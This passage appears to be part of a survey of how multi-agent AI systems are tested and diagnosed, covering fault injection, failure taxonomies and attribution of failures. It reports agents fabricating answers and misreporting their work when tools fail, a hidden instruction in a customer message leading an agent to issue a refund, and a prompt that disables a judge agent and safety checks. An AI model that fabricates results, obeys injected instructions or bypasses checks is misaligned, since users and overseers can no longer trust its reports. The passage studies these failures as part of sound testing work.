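They then tried the same delays in ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests software. Delaying one message by a second lengthened the average run by 59 seconds, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs must have raised the average. Ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the increase, since a one-second delay doesn't change the models' input. A run that lasted a minute longer for other reasons would look as if the delay had been amplified sixtyfold.

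The tool can't yet inject memory faults. It also can't yet compare two traces automatically, so testers have to inspect them by hand or use the diagnostic methods in the next section.

### Fifteen faults in three teams

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, defined 15 fault types and injected them without changing the structure of the teams under test.

| Affected part | Fault types | How MAS-FIRE injects them |
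|---|---|---|
| Planning | Impossible plan; missing key information | A model rewrites an agent's output |
| Reasoning | Hallucination | A model rewrites an agent's output |
| Tool use | Wrong tool; wrong input; badly formatted input | A model rewrites the tool call, or code breaks its format |
| Memory | Lost history; too little room for context | Code deletes or compresses the history |
| Roles | Conflicting roles; blind trust in another agent | The injector edits an agent's standing instructions |
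| User's request | Contradictory request; vague request | A model rewrites the request |
| Messages | Message returned to sender; many duplicates; wrong recipients | Code changes the routing but not the content |

The tests covered three teams of agents, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles, and later agents can consult a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends back answers it marks as wrong. Camel pairs an instructor with an assistant to shop on a simulated website.

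The robustness score is the share of tasks solved in the fault-free run that the team still solves with the fault. The ranges below cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |
| Contradictory or vague request | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Message faults | Over 93% | Not tested |

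Table-Critic's review loop helped most with bad plans and confused roles, because it let the agents revise their work. MetaGPT's message pool helped when information went missing. In that case, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes, while Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%.

Jia and colleagues sort the ways a team recovers into four levels:

- **Mechanism:** the team's structure corrects the fault, for example through retries or a review loop.
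- **Rule:** fixed code handles it, for example by discarding duplicate messages.
- **Prompt:** an agent's instructions keep it in its role.
- **Reasoning:** the model notices that something is wrong and works around it.

Fixed rules handled every message fault in MetaGPT. Retries and similar mechanisms corrected every tool error they responded to, though in the worst case only about 61% of those tasks then succeeded. Hallucinations and contradictory requests were well formed, so they got past most of these defences, and the main protection was the model's reasoning.

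A stronger model helped with some faults and hurt with others. When MAS-FIRE planted hallucinations in MetaGPT, the system kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. But when MAS-FIRE told Table-Critic's judge to trust all answers, GPT-5 usually followed the instruction and the system kept only 6% of its successes, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and the system kept 71%. Following instructions is normally desirable, but here it let a faulty prompt disable the judge, which is a reason to put important checks in code that a prompt cannot switch off.

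The comparison between teams is less certain than it looks from the scores, because each team did a different kind of task and each task had only one fault-free run. Camel with GPT-5 solved 38% of its tasks without faults. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would have been lost in a second fault-free run, but the robustness score counts every loss as an effect of the fault. A vague request can also make success nearly impossible. If "sort by revenue descending" becomes "organize the data appropriately", even a perfect agent would have to ask the user what to do, and some teams had no way to ask.

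### When tools fail

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested single agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old. In the main fault setting, 15% to 20% of tool calls failed. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that the simpler design is more robust, but the difference could be due to chance.

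The same caution applies to the ranking of fault types. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, 96.25% with a mixture of faults and 93.75% with rate limits. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the highest and lowest differ by only four runs. The tasks may also have been too easy to reveal much.

Gupta chose the mix of faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) instead based theirs on reported incidents. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GPT-4o classified the failures, and researchers checked a sample of 117 discussions. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit error messages and 91% are permanent, meaning they recur on every call until somebody fixes them.

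Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks with two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They ran each task without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. The second condition checks that the injector itself does no harm. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

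The larger model was no more fault-tolerant than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of faulted runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, and kept about the same share of its fault-free score. The uncertainty is large enough to hide a modest advantage for either model. A larger model also had little chance to do better, because a permanent fault affected every call to every tool, starting with the first. In about two thirds of cases, the agent got only error messages. One agent honestly reported that it couldn't search a map service and received a score of zero.

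The result may differ when agents have another way to get the answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave each of their 30 tasks an alternative route, such as a second source for the same data. They ran four agents, including two newer models, 2,100 times with faults.

| Model | Correct answer | Honest failure | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
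| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Here the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one. But these are raw success rates, so part of the difference may come from general ability rather than a better response to faults.

The type of fault made a large difference. Agents fabricated answers in 38% of runs with incomplete data and 15% of runs where the system denied them access. In one run, a file reader returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in five other agent setups, which passed 92% of tests with failed tool calls but only about half of those with bad data.

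Kaynar and colleagues also used the faults to test a remedy in which a second model monitored the agent for signs of trouble and software checked the numbers in the agent's answer against the tools' outputs. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38% to 32% with incomplete data. If a tool returns only half the rows, their sum still matches the tool's output, so the check finds nothing wrong.

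Other tests have used newer models, including the frontier models in Li's experiments with lost replies. Most of these tests involve single agents, so they do not show how a team of current models would handle MAS-FIRE's faults.

### How many runs are enough?

Iannillo and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare completion rates with and without an injected fault. Each pair consists of a clean run and a faulted run of the same task. The test counts only the pairs with different results, because a pair in which both runs succeed or both fail gives no evidence of a difference. It then checks whether the fault broke significantly more tasks than it "fixed". A fault can seem to fix a task because the model happened to do better in the faulted run.

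If *d* is the difference in success rates and *ψ* is the share of pairs with different results, the number of pairs needed is about

*n* = (1.96√*ψ* + 0.84√(*ψ* − *d*²))² / *d*².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a two-sided test a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which in practice means using a different task for each pair. With *d* = 0.10, the number of pairs needed depends on how much the results vary by chance.

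| Situation | Tasks the fault breaks | Tasks it "fixes" | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault only does harm | 10% | 0% | 77 |
| Results vary somewhat | 15% | 5% | 155 |
| The two runs are unrelated | 24% | 14% | 296 |

A tester who doesn't know how much the results vary should plan for about 300 pairs, or 600 runs. Repeating ten tasks thirty times also produces 300 pairs, but it gives little evidence about other tasks. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% would take almost four times as many pairs.

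Results can vary between runs even when the model's sampling randomness is turned off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that scores on a coding benchmark still varied with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points because of variation in the computing infrastructure. Repeating the clean runs as well as the faulted ones helps, because it shows how much a task's results vary without a fault. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers flipped two bits in a randomly chosen weight of a language model. They ran each task 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one.

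### What an injected fault may not show

Even a precise result may not predict real failures. Iannillo and colleagues matched the types of faults they injected to public reports, but people are more likely to report a permanent error than a brief one. To imitate an incorrect output, they replace about a third of the words at random, whereas a real tool might return yesterday's price in the correct format. They also leave out incomplete data, the fault that misled Kaynar and colleagues' agents most often.

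Some natural failures would be hard to anticipate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined a public collection of failed runs. In 45% of the failures in one part of the collection, a crash caused by a model provider's content filter ended the run, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

Testing one fault at a time can miss failures that occur only when two faults are combined. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with several hazards, separately and together. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Some of these may have been due to chance, since a rerun with a single hazard might also have produced them.

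A low score under combined faults does not by itself show that the faults interact. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested a software team on GPT-4.1 mini. The team scored 73% without faults, 48% when agents stopped at random, 52% with garbled prompts and 64% with garbled outputs. If each fault removed the same share of successes regardless of the others, all three together would lower the score to about 30%. The measured score was 24%, but scores varied enough between trials that this is consistent with 30%.

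Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. MAS-FIRE's 15 fault types form 105 pairs, and 155 faulted runs per pair would total more than 16,000. Zhou and colleagues mention lineage-driven fault injection, which narrows the search by targeting the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil a result.

The agent's choices also affect what a test measures, because the agent may never trigger the fault. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs, it never made the call that would have done so. In Iannillo and colleagues' study, 55 of the 450 runs assigned a fault received none. In one of these, the agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Leaving such runs out raises the average drop in score from 60% to 67%, but makes the comparison less fair, because the agent's behaviour then determines which runs count. A tester should first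 report the result for all assigned runs, then how many faults took effect.

Agents may also differ in whether they see evidence of the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made an airline tool falsely report that it had changed a reservation. The agents, which ran on models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, could discover this by looking up the reservation again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In only 17 of those 101 runs had the agent seen the unchanged reservation beforehand. In 27 it saw the reservation too late, and in 57 it never looked. The overall failure rate combines these cases, but an agent that never checks needs a different remedy from one that ignores what it finds.

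## Classifying failures and finding their cause from traces

When agents fail in ordinary use, the operator usually must work out from the trace alone what kind of failure occurred and which step caused it, whereas a tester who injects a fault knows in advance what went wrong.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known classification is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Experts read 150 traces from popular agent frameworks and sorted the problems into 14 failure modes. Their agreement, measured on only 15 traces, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled 1,642 traces.

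| Category | Share of labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a finished step; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning; ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 24% | Checking the result wrongly or not at all |

The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old, so the shares are a poor guide to current systems. A label also shows only that a behaviour occurred, not that it made the run fail. Cemri and colleagues report that verification failures are frequent in successful runs too.

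*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou et al., 2026) compares failed debates with successful ones. The agents, which ran on open-weight models, answered questions over several rounds. In 94.9% of 3,211 failed debates, the agents did not recover from an error. A high rate is expected, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer is almost by definition one in which no agent corrected the error. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative.

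| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after correction | 8% | 60% |

At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, so finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that the error caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions, while increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference.

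Both taxonomies mostly cover agents that work for the same person or company. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents with separate employers, private documents and sometimes opposed interests. From more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they derived 20 failure modes in four categories:

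- **Discovery and delegation:** an agent never contacts a colleague that has what it needs.
- **Grounding and consistency:** an agent acts on a wrong picture of what others hold, or the parties file records that disagree.
- **Verification:** an agent accepts another's claim without checking it.
- **Conduct and fidelity:** an agent breaks the rules of the exchange or its own employer's instructions.

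No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one legal case, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but an agent it had never contacted had the document. Shekkizhar and colleagues could establish this by comparing what agents wrote with logs of what each one could access, whereas someone reading only the conversation could not tell an honest mistake of this kind from a lie.

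### Coordination or concurrency?

Researchers disagree about what many of these labels mean. *Position* argues that failures usually blamed on poor coordination are often concurrency faults, and attributes MAST's whole misalignment category to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan says that taxonomies like MAST record "a different failure class", such as repeated steps and actions that contradict an agent's reasoning. Khan thinks these taxonomies largely lack concurrency faults because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state.

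*Position* overstates what MAST shows. It uses an older figure of 36.9% for misalignment. The largest mode in that category, at 13.2% of all labels, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can occur with no other agent present. The two modes that most resemble stale or missing information, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3% of labels.

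Ignored input is a good test case because it could have either cause. Suppose a planner announces at 10:00:00 that a product will launch on Friday. At 10:00:20 a reviewer corrects the day to Monday, and at 10:00:45 a third agent, the scheduler, books the launch for Friday. A transcript lists the messages in that order, so a reader would conclude that the scheduler ignored the correction.

To find out, an investigator needs to know when the scheduler's model call began and exactly what text the model received. If the correction was missing from that text, the investigator can add it and rerun the call several times.

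| Call began | Correction in the text? | Usual result with the correction added | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:10 | No | Monday | A stale read caused the wrong booking |
| 10:00:10 | No | Friday | The read was stale, but the scheduler would probably have erred anyway |
| 10:00:30 | No | Monday | The software lost or delayed the message, or cut it from the context |
| 10:00:30 | Yes | No change to test | The scheduler misjudged a correction it had received |

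A trace of only finished messages is not enough to tell these cases apart. Cemri and colleagues similarly note that information can be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost the conversation history.

The disagreement is partly about which systems to study. *Position* limits its claim to agents that share state they can change, but it counts an agent's mailbox as shared state, so the claim covers the late correction. It also cites better evidence than the MAST shares, because it includes a comparison that changes the suspected cause and measures the result. In one coding system, teams succeeded 63.3% of the time when each agent had an isolated copy of the files and 55.5% without isolated copies, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. Isolated copies may also help in other ways, however.

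Khan's reading fits the recorded traces better, since the detector described earlier found no stale generation in 600 of them. But this may change as more teams work in parallel. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a failure mode in which the lead agent files its report before the others have replied. This is at least partly a timing problem, and it became more common in larger teams.

### Which agent, and which step?

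Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. Researchers usually define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have made the run succeed.

Research on automatically finding the cause of a failure largely began with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The highest accuracy any method reached was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5 with a plain prompt still named the right agent in only 44.6% of cases and the right step in 16.3%.

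Some of these "wrong" answers may be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that language models seem bad at attribution largely because benchmarks count only one answer as correct.

*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark released in July 2026, creates its own failures so that nobody has to work out the cause afterwards. Its software exactly replays the start of a successful run, injects one error and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test an attribution method, only runs that then fail are included. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. A resumed run can also fail by chance, so the label blaming the injected error is most convincing if the run would reliably have succeeded without it.

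*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports results for three models on 311 of these runs, which come from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These scores are much higher than those from 2025, but the runs are of a different kind and the injected errors were easy to spot. A simple classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs. It scored the words of each step separately, so it could not have noticed that a step contradicted an earlier one.

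The injection also left a clue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in all but one of the runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning, while models without this training lost at most 9. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", though that saturation may partly reflect clues like this one.

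On the 163 real failed runs in a second benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found the first faulty turn 50.3% of the time, the same rate as a word-based classifier that was given one turn at a time.

| Source of the error | Word-based classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected by researchers | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Made by the agents themselves | 20.0% | 54.5% |

The tie therefore depends on the mix of failures, and GPT-4.1 would serve an operator much better. The two groups also contain different kinds of task, so the source of the error may not explain the whole gap. *LongRCA Bench* avoids injected errors by collecting 1,140 failures that arose naturally, but it needs people to identify their causes.

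### Running the agents again

All these judges read a transcript and infer what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead tests it by running the agent again. The method has four steps:

1. Keep every action before the chosen step as it was.
2. Have the model choose the action at that step again from the same context.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
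4. Compare how often the reruns fail with the failure in the original run.

Many reruns are needed because the model may choose differently each time. An earlier tool, *AgenTracer*, replaced the suspect action with a correct one, which shows whether the correction would have made the run succeed. Resampling instead shows how likely the agent was to choose a better action on its own.

In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund causes the harm, but that step only carries out the decision before it.

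Suppose that when the agent chooses its second action again, 40% of reruns end in a refund, and when it chooses its third or fourth again, all of them do. Choosing the first action again will also give about 40%, because the agent then makes the decision at the second step afresh. We therefore can't tell the first two steps apart by the size of the effect. Shah's rule selects the last step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the second.

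### When two causes are both necessary

This rule doesn't work when a failure requires two mistakes. In the online shop example, suppose the proposing agent misreads the traffic 30% of the time and the reviewer independently skips its check 30% of the time. The shop goes offline only if both happen, as they did in the run under investigation. The table shows how the chance of an outage depends on which mistakes we keep when the agents make their other choices again.

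| Mistakes kept in place | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| The misreading only | 30% |
| The skipped check only | 30% |
| Neither | 9% |

Correcting either mistake would have prevented the outage. Under the usual definition, the decisive step is the misreading because it came first, while under Shah's rule it is the skipped check because that was the last chance to avoid the outage. Each approach therefore leaves out one of the two mistakes that were necessary for the outage.

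Adding up separate effects does not work either. Rerunning from the proposal, which also repeats the review, lowers the chance of an outage by 91 percentage points, and rerunning from the review lowers it by 70. The sum is 161 points, but the difference between keeping both mistakes and keeping neither is 91.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each mistake's contribution over every order in which the mistakes can be added. Adding the misreading first raises the chance of an outage from 9% to 30%, or 21 points. Adding it second raises the chance from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. The average is 45.5 points, and the skipped check gets the same share, so the two add up to 91 points. Shah tested the method on an artificial model with these probabilities and obtained shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

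The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps. Twenty steps have about a million combinations of kept and repeated actions, so Shah's software tests only a sample. The method has been tested only on small artificial models, and it does not cover tools with real side effects, where repeating a step could send the same payment many times.

Even a perfect attribution only identifies a step where a change would have helped, and the agent at that step may not have broken a rule. In the pump dealer's case, the intake agent's step was decisive because a summary that mentioned the discount would have prevented the wrong charge, but the agent met its specification. For an emergent failure, attribution can help locate a good place for a repair, but the specification may be what needs to change.

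### Evidence that a rerun is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want such experiments to become the standard of evidence. They argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want researchers who claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure to freeze the system mid-run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They also accept estimates from a less demanding method if researchers have validated it against such experiments.

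A count of successful attacks can mislead if it ignores how often each attack route was tested. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered their attacks that way. The count therefore reflected how the collection was built and gave no evidence that service responses were more dangerous than other routes.

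If an agent wrongly deleted a file, removing the mistake from its context does not restore the file, so a rerun measures only the effect of what the agent remembers. To measure the mistake's full effect, the investigator has to restart from before the deletion or repair both the history and the files.

A restored system may also differ from the original in ways that a check misses. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original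 run.

They therefore ask investigators to restore a run, change nothing, and measure how closely it matches the original before interpreting the effect of any change. According to their review, no existing method, including Shah's, reports this comparison. The final results of the 24 runs never differed, so it is unclear how often such mismatches would lead an investigator to blame the wrong step. Exact replay may also be impossible with a hosted model. In that case, investigators can instead run both versions many times and show that the restored system behaves like the original on average.

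This standard takes too many resources to apply to every failed run. A transcript reader can suggest two or three possible causes, and the investigator can then test only those.

### Diagnosing faults outside the model

Some failures begin in the surrounding software, with a slow tool or a message sent to the wrong agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, built AgentChaosBench to test whether language models can recognise such faults from telemetry, the record of each call's timing, status, input and output. They injected ten types of fault into five applications, each with three to five agents, and recorded 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones. They removed anything showing that the faults had been injected, then gave five models one run at a time and a list of the possible faults.

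The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%. The table shows how often the correct fault was among its first three guesses.

| Injected fault | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Tool responds slowly | 11 |
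| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Another agent responds slowly | 7 |
| Tool output is corrupted | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Agent repeats the same call | 2 |
| Safety check is bypassed | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the context | 0 |

The model did well when the telemetry contained an explicit error, and poorly on most other faults. Its weakness on repeated calls is surprising, because the telemetry gave the number of identical calls. A few lines of ordinary code could flag three or more identical calls, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such rules. Their results cover only one leading model. When they ran it again, its first guess changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

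Giving a model a normal run of the same task for comparison helped it recognise some faults. Qwen3-14B recognised oversized responses 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often. The comparison did not help with bypassed safety checks, because the normal run also contained a "pass" from the safety check, and a false pass looks exactly like a real one. To detect a false pass, an investigator has to know the policy and apply it again to the original request.
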